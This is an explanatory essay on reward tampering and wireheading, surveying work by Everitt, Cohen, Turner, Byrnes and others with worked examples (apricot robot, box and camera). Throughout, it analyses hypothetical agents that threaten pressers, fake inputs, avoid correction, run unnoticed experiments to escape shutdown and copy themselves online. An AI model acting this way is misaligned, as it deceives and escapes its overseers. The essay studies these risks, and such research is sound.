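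Majha and colleagues conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming are the only two types of misalignment, meaning conflict between the agent's goals and its designers'. This fits agents that maximize reward, but it seems too strong in general because a trained system may pursue something else. Suppose the apricots always lay near a window during training, and the robot learned to carry things to the window. In a new room it would carry the apricots away from the plate and earn nothing. The reward rule is correct and the robot hasn't interfered with the reward process, but it still isn't doing what its designers want.

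### Wanting the press and wanting the number

These schemes classify an agent's behavior but don't identify its goals. For example, a system could want the human to press the button without wanting the reward number that follows.

Eating when hungry produces a reward signal in the brain, and that signal is probably part of why people learn to want food. But a hungry person wants to eat, and may have no interest in a wire that would produce the signal without the meal. Similarly, wanting a person to press a button is a goal about the world outside the system, not a desire to wirehead, even if reward produced that goal.

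Offering to set the reward number to its maximum without a button press would distinguish a system whose goal is a high number from one whose goal is for the presser to press. The first should accept, while the second would gain nothing. There are also intermediate cases, such as a system whose goal is for the button to be down, regardless of who or what is holding it there.

A goal about the world is not necessarily safer. A system that wants a particular person to press a particular button has a reason to keep that person nearby and willing to press it, and could use threats to do so. This would be reward tampering, even though the system does not want to wirehead.

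### What the designers meant to allow

Everything an agent does in the presser's sight influences the presser, and good work is meant to. A definition of tampering therefore has to separate proper from improper influence. Everitt and colleagues do this with "intended conditions", which the designers assume will hold, perhaps without saying so. The designers hope that under these conditions the reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

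For the apricot robot, the conditions might be that only the presser touches the button and that nobody pressures them. Similarly, the robot tampers with an input only if it changes how the input relates to the facts by more than the designers intended. Turning its head changes what its camera shows, but the designers expected that, so it isn't tampering.

Nobody can identify tampering from behaviour alone, because it depends on what the designers wanted. Suppose two workshops have identical robots and buttons. In one, the designers let the robot press the button to report that it has finished, and a person checks the plate later. In the other, only a person may press it. A video of the robot pressing the button would look the same in both workshops, and the robot would receive the same reward, but only the robot in the second workshop is tampering. Everitt and colleagues make this point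 about their own simulation, in which certain tiles change the reward function. The usual mathematical description of states, actions and rewards does not mark those tiles as part of a reward function or show that the designers wanted the agent to avoid them.

Majha and colleagues try to define wireheading without referring to the designers' intentions. They compare the agent with one that can affect the outside world but not its own parts, and count any direct action on those parts as wireheading. They concede that this may include some desirable behaviour, such as an agent correcting a mistake in its reward function. A robot that wipes a dirty lens would also count, because it has changed how the world affects its sensors. It would not count under a definition based on the conditions the designers intended, provided they wanted a clean lens.

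Any appeal to intentions has to specify whose intentions count. Everitt and colleagues list the rats among their examples of reward function tampering, but the experimenters wired up the lever so that the rats would press it. Pressing it is tampering only if the standard is what the brain's reward system normally does for a rat, and nobody wrote that standard down.

### Hard cases

A robot that puts a brick on the button is tampering, because the designers assumed that a person would press it. The kind of tampering depends on what counts as the reward function. If it is the presser's judgement, the brick has replaced its output, which is reward function tampering. If it is the code that turns "button down" into 1, the brick is false input. The definition of tampering doesn't require a motive, so a robot that accidentally knocks a brick off a shelf onto the button has arguably tampered too.

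A robot that tapes a picture of an apricot over its camera lens is tampering with its input, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by the features that matter to the task, in this case whether an apricot is on the plate. Roughly, the test is how the input would change if someone changed that feature. With the picture in place, adding or removing a real apricot doesn't change the input, so the robot has broken the connection between the input and what is on the plate.

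A wax apricot on the plate is harder to classify. If somebody put a real apricot next to it, the camera would show both. So one could argue that the camera works and that "looks like an apricot" was a bad criterion, which would make this specification gaming. One could also argue that the designers relied on there being no convincing fakes in the room, and that the robot broke this condition.

A presser who has been threatened knows that the plate is empty but presses anyway, so the press no longer reflects what they think. This is reward function tampering, and it is feedback tampering too if the presses also train a reward model. It is not wireheading in the narrow sense, because the signal comes from a genuine press. A bribe has the same effect if the presser works for someone else. If the presser owns the robot, and the robot offers to wash the dishes in return for a press, the deal looks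 more like an ordinary trade, but the press still no longer means that there is an apricot on the plate.

Flattery is harder to classify because it changes the presser's judgement itself. People who design an assistant usually want it to be pleasant, so they have already allowed it some influence over the user's mood, perhaps without deciding how much. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. They would call this tampering if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are meant to serve useful content. If the algorithms were meant to cheer people up, some of the same influence would be intended.

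A robot can influence its reward with a true argument. If the presser thinks the fruit on the plate is a small peach, the robot can explain that it is an apricot. This makes the press more accurate, so on most views it is legitimate. But the robot can also persuade the presser by choosing which truths to mention. It might describe the apricot in detail and leave out that it crushed three others on the way. Whether that is tampering depends on whether the designers expected a full report or only true statements.

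The robot might also convince the presser that a nectarine would do just as well. That would change what the presser wants rather than what they believe about the plate. The definitions are little help here because Everitt and colleagues assume that the intended task is fixed.

If the robot builds a second button and connects it to the same input, it can earn reward without changing the original button or how its presser behaves. The new button bypasses the presser's judgement, so this is reward function tampering. It is also wireheading in the narrow sense if the new wire leads straight into the learning algorithm. An unconnected button would leave the reward process intact, so building one would not be tampering. The case is harder to classify if the robot gives a working second button to another member of staff who is easier to please, because the designers may have said that a person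 must press without saying which person.

Suppose a robot's reward function counts pears as apricots, and the robot avoids the engineer who has come to fix it. Under the definition in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, this is not reward function tampering, because the agent must change the function and the robot has changed nothing. The question doesn't arise for Majha and colleagues, who assume that nobody updates the reward function after launch. Everitt and colleagues do count this as tampering, because the designers were relying on the correction to make the reward function match the one they intended.

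Some resistance is still legitimate under their definition. A robot that rejects a forged update from an intruder is preserving the conditions the designers set. A robot that accepts every genuine update but argues against it first, or one that finishes a two-hour job before letting the engineer in, is harder to classify. The designers would have to specify how much argument and delay they meant to allow.

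## Why reward data cannot show whether the task or the press is wanted

Suppose the apricot robot has earned 10,000 presses. Each time, a real apricot lay on the plate, the presser approved of it, the button went down and a signal reached the computer. The robot could not work out from this record which of these events brings reward, because all four happened every time.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues that this ambiguity is dangerous. It calls the reward a message and what the reward is supposed to report the referent. An agent that gets a large reward because something has satisfied people may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. According to the paper, "no observation can refute that", and this gives the agent a reason to take control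 of how its reward arrives.

### The box and the camera

Cohen and Hutter explain the problem in The Conversation by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is never wrong, so the example leaves out the difficulty of measuring what people want. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

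To choose actions that bring reward, the agent needs some idea of where reward comes from. Its past rewards have always equalled the number on the box, but they have also always equalled the number the camera saw. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models of reward, because the box is further from the agent's computations than the camera is. Call them the box hypothesis, $H_b$, and the camera hypothesis, $H_c$. For a record of rewards $D$, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

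$$\frac{P(H_c\mid D)}{P(H_b\mid D)}=\frac{P(H_c)}{P(H_b)}\times\frac{P(D\mid H_c)}{P(D\mid H_b)}.$$

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every past reward equally well, so the last fraction is 1. The odds therefore stay what they were before the first reward, no matter how many rewards are recorded.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by making the number on the box differ from the number the camera records. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a sheet of paper reading 0.9 in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera hypothesis predicts 0.9. The agent will get 0.9, because the computer takes its number from the camera. From then on, the agent can expect more reward from controlling what the camera records than from improving the world.

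Three tricks would separate the four events in the apricot robot's record:

| Reward comes when... | Real apricot | Wax apricot fools the presser | Arm leans on the button | Current goes straight into the wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an apricot is on the plate | Yes | No | No | No |
| the presser approves | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| the button is down | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| a signal reaches the computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

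The robot would get reward in all four cases, so only the last hypothesis remains. The reverse trick is impossible because reward never arrives without the signal.

Real training data is probably less evenly balanced than this. Pressers make mistakes, and a press for an empty plate tests the two explanations without the robot having to arrange it. The robot could dismiss a few such presses as noise. But if they follow a pattern, such as happening whenever the light is poor, "the presser approves" will predict them better than "an apricot is on the plate".

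The ambiguity also arises without any reward. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines a teacher who shows an AI objects and tells it which are strawberries. The teacher means the fruit, but the AI sees only pixels from a webcam. If it learns a concept about pixels, it might pursue its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam. Yudkowsky presents this as an open problem and suggests that a solution would be a program that goes after the real strawberry even when it could fool its own senses.

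The agent can use the sheet of paper to learn where its reward number comes from, but not what people wanted when they set up the camera. What people wanted makes no difference to an agent that simply maximizes observed reward. An agent that treats reward as evidence about what people want might reason that the paper had made that evidence unreliable. But it could not rule out that people wanted the number itself, since every reward it got is also consistent with that.

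### Six assumptions and their weak points

Getting from this ambiguity to a dangerous agent takes several more steps. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen goes through six assumptions in this order:

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes understanding the value of information.
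3. It does not start out regarding the camera hypothesis as far less plausible than the box hypothesis.
4. Experimenting to find out which is right costs it relatively little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, it is probably possible for it to take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

If the first four hold, the agent runs the experiment and adopts the camera hypothesis. The other two are about whether it could then secure control of the camera against people who object.

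Many systems do well without any hypotheses about reward. Cohen accepts that training can produce such a policy for narrow tasks, but he has in mind an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must spend its first few attempts at each game guessing what scores points and testing its guesses. He thinks many economically valuable jobs are like this.

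The argument applies less clearly to a system that receives no reward while it works, such as a language model after training. Cohen replies that an agent that must discover its aim as it works has to treat some observation as evidence about that aim. A chat assistant might treat the words "perfect, that's great" as such evidence, and it could then interfere with what its microphone picks up. This reply assumes that the assistant cares about the evidence, but Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues that a trained system need not aim at reward.

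Cohen has designed an agent that breaks the assumption about rational planning. He expects that people would have to build such an agent deliberately, and that normal progress in reinforcement learning will lead to agents that plan rationally. This is a forecast about engineering, since his own design shows that the definition of a capable agent doesn't require rational planning.

A learner could also be strongly biased towards the hypothesis about the world. In Cohen's example of a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler idea than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and rewards me when it judges that I have won", and a rational agent would spend no time on the second. Suppose a learner halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit needed to state it. If the camera hypothesis takes 30 more bits than the box hypothesis,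 it starts about a billion times less likely, and testing it would be a waste of time. If it takes three more bits, it starts eight times less likely and may be worth testing.

Cohen replies that an agent working in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis needs few extra bits. He also thinks that an agent will be bad at its job if it commits to one of two hypotheses that its data can't separate. Suppose a game character has always found the star at the right-hand end of the level. When the star moves to the left, a good player tries one idea and quickly switches if it fails.

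This argument is persuasive for the star but less so for the camera. A player that can't give up "go right" does badly in training, because the star eventually moves. But if the box and the camera agree throughout training, an agent that never considers the camera loses no reward. An agent that has learned to be open-minded in general might still consider the camera, but that needs to be shown. Of the six assumptions, this one depends most on the particular learner and its training.

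Whether a test is cheap depends on the horizon and on who is watching. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 a day, control of the camera would earn 1, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance. If it could certainly take control once it knew the answer, then over 1,000 days the answer is worth

$$0.1\times(1-0.9)\times1{,}000=10$$

units of reward, and over 10 days it is worth only 0.1. Holding up a sheet of paper takes a few seconds. But if there is a 2% chance that somebody sees this and switches the agent off for good, the expected loss over 1,000 days is about 18, so the agent should leave the paper alone. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave in the way he describes. For the rest, he expects a brilliant agent to find a cheap experiment, which in this example means one that nobody notices.

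Taking control may also be impossible. Chess moves, for instance, offer no obvious way to reach the computer that scores the game. Cohen thinks engineers could probably restrict a more general agent in a similar way, by sealing it in a room with its operator and making it care only about reward it receives before the door opens. He worries more about agents with wider access. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the 2022 paper, quotes an example that the paper calls crude. An agent with an internet connection sets up countless unmonitored helpers, and one of them buys, steals or builds a robot to replace the operator and give high rewards. The example assumes that nobody spots the helpers.

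Cohen limits the argument to very capable agents with long horizons. In the interview he says that an agent which can't take over the world gets shut off if it does anything that looks bad, so tampering would be a poor way for it to maximize long-term reward. If a weaker system tampers in plain view, the cause is probably something other than a plan to maximize long-term reward.

The last assumption, about winning contests, seems almost true by definition when there are only two sides. But people might have other AI systems to help them. Cohen answers that those helpers would want control of their own rewards too, so the most advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This works only if the helpers also satisfy the first four assumptions, since helpers with no interest in controlling their rewards would have no reason to accept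 the offer.

Only some of the steps are deductions. If the box and the camera have always agreed, past rewards can't separate the two hypotheses. If the computer takes its number from the camera, the paper test will support the camera hypothesis. And a rational agent will run a test that it expects to gain from. The assumptions are judgements about what advanced agents will be like, and Cohen mostly describes them as likely. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be about 53%. They are surely not independent, since an agent clever enough to take over the world is also more likely to find an experiment with little downside.

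### Rewards that may be corrupt

An earlier paper asks what any agent, however clever, could learn about the intended reward from the observed one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start from a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of states, actions and rewards. Each state has a reward, here between 0 and 1. They then add a corruption function $C$, which may change the reward before the agent sees it. With $R^*(s)$ for the intended reward in state $s$, the observed reward is

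$$R(s)=C_s\big(R^*(s)\big).$$

The agent knows which state it is in and sees $R(s)$, but it doesn't see $R^*$ or $C$. This setup is called a corrupt reward Markov decision process.

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always reads 1. $C_s$ turns every intended reward into 1 when the robot is in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in a state where nothing is wrong. The model treats a software bug, a deceived supervisor and a hijacked channel the same way, because each changes the number that reaches the agent.

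"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, which is how much less intended reward an agent collects than one that knew everything would have. Suppose a robot can be either in the shower or in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes, and it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. There is a possible world where both numbers are correct, and another where both are corrupt and the shower is really worth 0 and the kitchen 1. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds.

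If the system spends 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 0 in the first world and 100 in the second. If it spends them in the kitchen, the figures are reversed. Dividing its time equally gives a regret of 50 in both worlds. It can't guarantee a regret below 50, because every step that avoids regret in one world adds to it in the other.

The paper's "no free lunch" theorem extends this to any number of states. If every intended reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy $\pi$,

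$$\text{worst-case regret of }\pi\ \ge\ \tfrac12\times\text{the largest worst-case regret of any policy}.$$

The proof pairs each world with a second one, in which the intended reward is $1-R^*(s)$ instead of $R^*(s)$ and the corruption function is $C_s(1-x)$ instead of $C_s(x)$. These two changes cancel out, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and must behave the same way. Over $t$ steps, its intended rewards in the two worlds always add up to $t$, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other.

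Everitt and colleagues say that this result is not surprising, because observed reward has no connection with intended reward if every kind of corruption is possible. Nobody thinks corruption is unlimited in the real world. The theorem is useful because it shows that designers must say which kinds of corruption they are ruling out, and that they can't get the answer from the reward data.

The paper next assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, that many states have high intended reward, and that only a few are corrupt. Even then, an agent that maximizes observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. If 100 states might be corrupt and only two are, the agent can lose as much as 0.99 of a possible 1 per step in the long run.

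An agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about intended reward can do just as badly. This matters for de Font Reaulx's proposal, in slides from 2026, to treat reward signals as information about value, not as value itself. Such an agent does not aim to inflate its observed reward. But once it has visited every state, it will usually prefer one, and in some possible world consistent with its observations, that state's reward is corrupt. This is a worst-case result, and an agent whose beliefs about corruption are roughly right could do well in most worlds. The worst case matters because in the paper's examples, such as the shower, the corruption is in exactly the state the agent prefers.

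The paper also reports a small simulation. One square of a grid gave a genuine reward of 0.9, and another gave an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0. After a million steps, agents trained by Q-learning, a standard model-free method, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and an intended reward below 0.01. Adding three more squares with genuine rewards did not help. One would expect this result, because Q-learning learns to maximize observed reward.

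### Information from outside the state

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot use information from other states to check the shower's reading of 1. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state's reward while in another. For example, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen about showers.

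Suppose the robot knows that at most one of the two states is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it sees a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. If both readings are right, the intended rewards are also 0 and 1. If the shower is corrupt, both intended rewards are 0, and if the kitchen is corrupt, both are 1. The robot can rule out only the fourth possibility, that both readings are wrong.

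With decoupled feedback, each state gives the robot a report on both states. Suppose that in the kitchen and in the shower, the robot receives the same report: the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt. The robot knows that at most one is, so the reported values must be correct.

If the two reports disagreed, the robot would know that one state was corrupt but might not know which. The general theorem therefore has a stronger condition. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every intended reward as long as it can check each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case the majority is right, since at most $q$ reports can be wrong. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough. The average regret of an agent that uses reward as evidence will then shrink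 to zero over time.

The impossibility result returns if the designers can't limit the corruption. If the reports agree in every state, the robot can't tell whether they are all honest or all corrupt in the same way. With a reward button, a presser who held the same false belief in every room would corrupt all the reports. The paper also assumes that the corruption function is fixed and that the agent always knows which state it is in. It leaves open what happens if the agent can influence the corruption, as a robot could by misleading its presser.

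The theorem also assumes that the agent is trying to maximize intended reward. Reports from the kitchen can show this agent that the shower reading is false. An agent that cares only about the number gets the same reports, but they only give it more accurate information about the intended reward, which it doesn't want. Outside information helps an agent find corrupt rewards, but doesn't make it care whether they are corrupt.

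### Withholding reward for tampering

A natural cure is to catch the agent tampering and withhold the reward. Suppose the presser inspects the plate closely, sends nothing for any wax apricot they spot, and sometimes misses one. Two hypotheses make these predictions:

| | Real apricot | Wax apricot, caught | Wax apricot, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only real apricots bring reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything that passes inspection brings reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
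| What the robot receives | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the presser catches a fake apricot and withholds the reward, the robot can't tell from this which hypothesis is right. If the goal is apricots, the fake earned nothing because it was not an apricot, so making fakes is pointless. If the goal is the press, the fake earned nothing because the presser noticed it, so the robot should make better fakes or interfere with the inspection.

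A missed fake counts in favour of the second hypothesis. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1% chance of an accidental press when no real apricot is there. Each missed fake then makes the second hypothesis about 100 times more likely relative to the first. Even if the robot initially thought the second hypothesis was 1,000 times less likely than the first, two missed fakes would make it about ten times more likely. Perfect inspection would only keep the odds where they started.

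Inspection reduces the reward the robot can expect from tampering. If the robot expects every fake to fail, it has no reason to make one, whichever hypothesis it holds. Once it thinks it can get past the inspection, its behaviour depends on which hypothesis it holds.

One of the hosts of Hear This Idea suggests something similar for the box and the camera. People could hold up sheets of paper during training and tell the agent that these rewards are not real. Cohen asks how they would tell it. If they press a cancel button, the camera hypothesis becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses cancel", and it fits the data as well as before. If cancelling means the agent receives no reward at all for that step, the hypothesis can predict any number for cancelled steps, because there is no observed reward to compare the prediction with.

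Cohen doesn't dismiss the idea completely. The exception makes the camera hypothesis slightly more complicated and leaves the box hypothesis unchanged. With enough such exceptions, a learner that prefers simple hypotheses might stop considering the camera hypothesis. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this could work. If it did, the reason would be the learner's preference for simplicity, since the rewards would still fit both hypotheses.

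## Whether training on reward makes a system want reward

Cohen's argument is about an agent that tries to work out where its reward comes from and then get more of it. Training may not produce such an agent. Suppose a person has pressed a reward button 10,000 times to train a robot to put rubbish in a bin. The robot might now want button presses, want rubbish in bins, or have a collection of habits and want nothing in particular.

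Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that training a system on reward does not by default make it want reward. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Earning a lot of reward in training doesn't show whether a system has this preference, because training seldom makes it choose between the two.

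### What a reward does to the system

Turner mainly has in mind policy-gradient methods, a model-free family of algorithms that developers widely use to train language models. One of the simplest is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. After the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and a reward $R$ arrives, the algorithm changes the system's parameters $\theta$ by

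$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the same action more likely in the same situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small fixed number, and the baseline $b$ is roughly the usual reward. The reward therefore determines how far the parameters move and whether the change makes the action more or less likely. The formula does not require the system to observe $R$, predict it or care about it.

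A reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which computations to strengthen. In Turner's example, someone is getting pizza with friends. The person thinks the shop is nearby, takes out their wallet and raises a slice to their mouth, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. The thoughts about the shop, the wallet and the slice become more likely next time.

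If the person had been thinking "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would have become stronger too. Enough repetitions could make them care about reward for its own sake. But on Turner's account, reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if they are already helping to choose actions, and doesn't create them.

### The robot that refuses the button

Turner then applies this to a reward button, which he renames a "cognition-updater" button to get rid of the pleasant associations of the word "reward". His argument has five steps:

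1. A person presses the button whenever the robot puts rubbish in the bin.
2. While the robot does this, its computations are mostly about recognizing rubbish, gripping it and finding the bin, so the presses strengthen those.
3. Later the robot learns, correctly, that presses cause the updates to its parameters.
4. It considers pressing the button itself, and predicts that this would make it more likely to press the button again.
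5. Training has given it no reason to want that. It judges plans by whether rubbish ends up in the bin, and this plan leaves the rubbish on the floor.

The robot even has a reason to refuse, because if it came to care about presses, it would stop clearing up rubbish, which is bad by its current values. Turner expects most goals to give a system the same reason, and he thinks this is why people mostly don't stimulate their own reward circuits directly.

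The robot may still seek control of the button. Quintin Pope, a researcher whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, points out that it would probably want control to stop anyone from changing its values. He classes this as seeking power, not reward, but the person who presses the button would lose control of it in either case.

One argument that training must produce reward optimizers relies on theorems that guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that these guarantees depend on conditions that real systems don't meet, such as trying every action. A person whose learning met these conditions would have to travel across the world for cocaine if that brought the most reward. A robot that has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the button by accident at each step, for example, has only about a 1% chance of hitting it in 10,000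 steps.

The other argument is that training keeps whatever earns reward, so the surviving system must want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If every bin in training is red, training equally favours a robot that heads for red things and one that heads for reward.

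### What Turner concedes

Turner accepts that a system that presses the button by chance early in training will learn to press it again. He would keep the button out of reach until the system can foresee how a press would affect it. He also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that plans directly for reward, would take the button, but he doubts that AIXI resembles anything people will train.

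Training on a wide range of tasks might also favour thoughts about reward. A thought such as "what will earn reward here?" can help with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, so training strengthens it on every task, while an interest in mazes helps only with mazes. Turner also guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He therefore expects intelligent trained systems to have some values about reward, but weaker ones than their values about the task.

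He made his largest concession in 2025. Readers had asked why a system early in training wouldn't already think "putting rubbish away will lead to reward", and he had replied that one might as well ask why it wouldn't think about the blue walls of the room. He now says he had not understood that a language model could acquire such thoughts in pretraining, when it learns to predict text and has not yet received any reward. RLHF may then strengthen these thoughts, and he regards this as a question for experiments.

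The post *demand characteristics*, about reward-seeking in language models, develops this possibility. Pretrained models already know about RLHF, reward models and tests of alignment. In training they can reason about what the grader is looking for, and reinforcement learning can amplify this reasoning because it earns high rewards. For these models, step 2 of the button argument is no longer safe to assume.

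### How a visible press becomes a goal

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of system to want the button pressed. This system is a future model-based AI that works somewhat like a human brain and keeps learning as it acts. It chooses plans using a value function, a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is. Reward trains the value function and so shapes which plans the system finds attractive.

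The training method is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of each situation towards the value of what came next. Write $v(s_t)$ for the estimate at step $t$, and $R_{t+1}$ for any reward that arrives on the way to the next situation. The update is

$$v(s_t)\leftarrow v(s_t)+\alpha\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma\,v(s_{t+1})-v(s_t)\right].$$

The quantity in brackets is the surprise, meaning how much better or worse things went than estimated. Suppose the rubbish robot always sees the rubbish land in the bin, then the presser's hand move, then the button go down, and then receives a reward of 1. All the estimates start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there is no discounting. After the first round, only the sight of the button going down has gained value, rising to 0.5. In the second round, some of that value passes back to the moving hand. After three rounds, the estimates are about 0.88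 for the button, 0.5 for the hand and about 0.13 for the binned rubbish.

With enough repetition all three values approach 1, so this head start doesn't last. Exceptions then separate the values. When the presser is at lunch, putting rubbish in the bin brings no reward, so the value of binned rubbish falls. When the presser hits the button by mistake, the reward still arrives, so the press keeps its value. As long as the robot keeps learning, the press is a more reliable sign of reward than binned rubbish.

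Byrnes thinks a button press is an easy goal to instil, much easier than something abstract such as helpfulness, because it is a conspicuous event that reliably comes just before the reward. For this to work, he thinks the system must see the press, perhaps on a video feed, and should already understand the world fairly well. It must also experience a few presses, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them rather than by hearing about them. The designers should weaken or remove other sources of reward, such as a built-in curiosity drive, which might otherwise outweigh the button. They should also establish a record of pressing the button when they promised to.

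A planner can learn what it wants from a handful of rewards and use its existing knowledge to work out how to get it. Byrnes gives the example of a person who needs only one delicious meal at a restaurant to want to go back, and can then book a table and find a way around the roadworks. A few presses might therefore be enough, even though AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, needed millions of rewards to become good at the game.

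Byrnes predicts that this system would want real button presses rather than the reward number. Shorting the wire behind the wall might look like a bad plan to it, since its value function has only learned to favour real presses. If it tried the plan once, though, the reward would arrive and the value function would update. Turner expects his robot to refuse the button for a similar reason, as both he and Byrnes think a system judges a plan by the values it has before carrying it out. They expect different values because Byrnes's system has watched the press bring reward, while Turner's robot has mostly had its rubbish-handling reinforced. Byrnes adds that Turner was probably thinking mostly of model-free training.

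### Hiding the button

If an AI comes to want the button pressed because it sees the press, the designers could hide the press. In Byrnes's example, an AI sends an email, and the designers pause it while they read the email and choose a score. They then restart the AI and deliver the reward as though it had arrived when the AI sent the email. The AI never sees a hand on a button or a disapproving face, so sending a good email should come to feel satisfying in itself, like swallowing food when hungry.

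One reader thought this sounded like Turner's robot, with stable values about the task, and asked why Byrnes still rejected the plan. Byrnes answered that the AI would learn some notion of sneakiness, because the designers can only score what they notice. It would come to value seeming to do the task, and would learn that getting caught, rather than misbehaving, is bad. He expects a capable AI with such values to try to copy itself onto the internet, where it could gain money and power.

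On this account, hiding the button gives the system a different goal but does not make it safe. As with the wax apricots, the argument depends on the designers sometimes being fooled, because training with perfect checks would not favour sneakiness.

### The addict who wants to quit

The comparison with drugs can also be used against Byrnes's argument. A commenter pointed out that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one. An AI might likewise see its desire for presses as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it. Or it might generalize strangely and pursue the internal state that a press causes, or some simple mixture of ideas that were active whenever the button was pressed.

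Byrnes replies that addicts want to quit because they have many other drives, and that the designers in his scenario would have switched those drives off in the system. The result would be a little like severe depression, in which music and friends lose their appeal, except that the button would keep its appeal. He says the commenter's worry about strange generalizations assumes a system that stops learning once people start to use it. A system that keeps learning might try pressing other red buttons, but it would get no reward from them and would soon stop.

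This reply works only for substitutes that bring no reward. Another commenter, in a separate exchange with Byrnes, imagined a dim agent that enjoys videos of the button being pressed, a smarter one that wants real presses, and a slightly smarter one still that notices the wire. Experience would teach the robot to lose interest in the videos, which bring no reward. But if it ever tried the wire, it would get the reward and learn to prefer the wire. Continued learning therefore keeps the robot pursuing button presses only while it can't get the reward another way, which is why Byrnes assumes good physical security and cybersecurity.

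Correction also comes too late for some mistakes. A robot that has deleted its desire for presses, or changed how it learns, may never experience the disappointment that would have corrected it. Byrnes acknowledges that the outcome is hard to predict because a system can take irreversible actions, such as modifying itself, and can deliberately avoid certain experiences.

### What a planner searches for

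Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects that Turner leaves out the systems that matter most. He argues that a system that plans by searching through possible futures does optimize reward. His example is AlphaZero, which combines a neural network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible moves. If it had merely learned to pursue things that tend to go with winning, such as capturing pieces, it would keep capturing them. But programs of this type, which are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin, give up pieces or territory to make the win safer when they are ahead and take big risks when they are behind.

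Gwern compares the network to a cache, which stores answers so that the search doesn't have to work them out again. Given enough time, the search would reach the ends of the possible games and score them by the true result, so errors in the network would no longer matter.

Turner agrees that a system optimizes reward if it works mostly by searching directly for reward. He denies that AlphaZero is such a system, because its search usually stops partway through the game and relies on the network's estimate of the position. The network learned from past rewards, and its estimates might track something that was only correlated with them. Gwern answers that the estimates are themselves derived from reward, and that more search and training keep correcting them towards it.

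Gwern's argument is more convincing as an account of how the programs play. But Go can't show what such a system would do near a reward button, because no move in Go or chess can change the code that scores the game. A robot's model of the world, however, could include its own reward button.

The robot's choice then depends on how it scores the futures it imagines. Suppose it compares putting rubbish away with leaning on the button. Its model predicts a reward of 0.9 for the rubbish and 1 for the button. Its value function, trained only on the rubbish, gives 0.9 to the rubbish and 0.2 to the button. The robot will lean on the button if it scores futures by predicted reward, but it will put the rubbish away if it uses the value function, even though it can predict that the button would bring more reward.

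Turner suggests that the answer may depend mainly on how much of a system's computation goes into search while it runs. If future systems search far ahead and score what they find by predicted reward, Gwern's objection fully applies. If they rely on learned judgements, the values formed in training matter more. A large network that has learned to plan internally is harder to classify, because nobody specified the goals it plans toward.

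### What selection leaves undecided

Another early reader of Turner's essay accepted that reward reinforces computations but still expected training to favour reward-seeking. The reader argued that "do what I expect to bring reward" will tend to get more reward than "do the task" wherever the two differ. They are bound to differ sometimes when a human presses the button.

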